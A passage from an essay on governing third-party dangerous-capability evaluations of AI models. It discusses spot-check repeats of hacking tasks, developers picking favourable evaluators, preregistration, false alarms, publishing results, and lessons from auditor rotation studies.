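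Repeating work also takes scarce expert time. A full second run of the 40 hacking tasks would double that time, but the second evaluator could repeat a random 8 for about a fifth of the effort. Suppose the first evaluator wrongly recorded 10 of the 40 tasks as beyond the model because it didn't get the model's best performance. A random 8 would include at least one of those 10 about 92 percent of the time. If only 2 tasks were wrong, the chance would fall to 36 percent. A small overlap is therefore good for detecting widespread problems but likely to miss rare mistakes. The developer should draw the sample after the first evaluator has finished, so that nobody takes special care over the tasks in it.

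The most serious objection to using several evaluators is that the developer can pick the most favourable result. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and they err independently. The model then has about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of being cleared if the developer needs only one favourable report, but a 0.8 percent chance (0.2³) if it needs all three. Using three evaluators can therefore make the release decision much worse or much better than using one, depending on how many must clear the model.

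The developer therefore has to name its evaluators and choose the rule before it sees any results. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator record its questions, methods and the system version before testing begins, and justify any later changes. *PREP-Eval v1.0* provides a step-by-step protocol for this, meant partly to expose selective reporting. It describes the protocol as particularly valuable for small and medium-sized teams, so it would suit the small developer.

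Requiring every evaluator to agree also makes it more likely that a false alarm will block a safe model. If each of the three independently has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, at least one will do so 27 percent of the time. A disagreement should therefore lead to a further test rather than an automatic ban. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that would reserve some money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The small developer could imitate this by budgeting for one retest a year and letting the head of safety spend the money without approval.

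Publishing all the test results makes it harder to hide an unfavourable one, provided readers know how many tests were run. The developer should therefore announce each test when it starts. If it announces three tests and publishes results for two, readers can ask about the third. Evaluators may still have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they can publish the overall result.

### Does rotation help?

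Accounting offers some evidence on whether the independence gained from rotation is worth the knowledge lost, and it is mixed.

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked extra hours in the first year, and that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years than later. South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010, and Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found that fees rose there with no significant change in audit quality. Changing the partner in charge of the audit, rather than the firm, looks more promising. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the successor's first year. Partners may take more care when they know someone else will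 soon review their work, and their successors may notice what they overlooked.

These studies measure audit quality indirectly, and a company that has to change audit firms can usually find another capable one. Kalkar and colleagues suggest transparent rotation or competitive selection where several evaluators qualify. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, will create an official designation for evaluators, which may eventually make qualified ones easier to find.

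Until then, the small developer can keep its evaluator and change only the person in charge, with the old and new leads working together on one release. It can also have the second firm repeat 8 of the 40 tasks once a year. The second firm then learns something about the developer's systems before it has to take over, and the first firm has reason to expect that someone will check its work.
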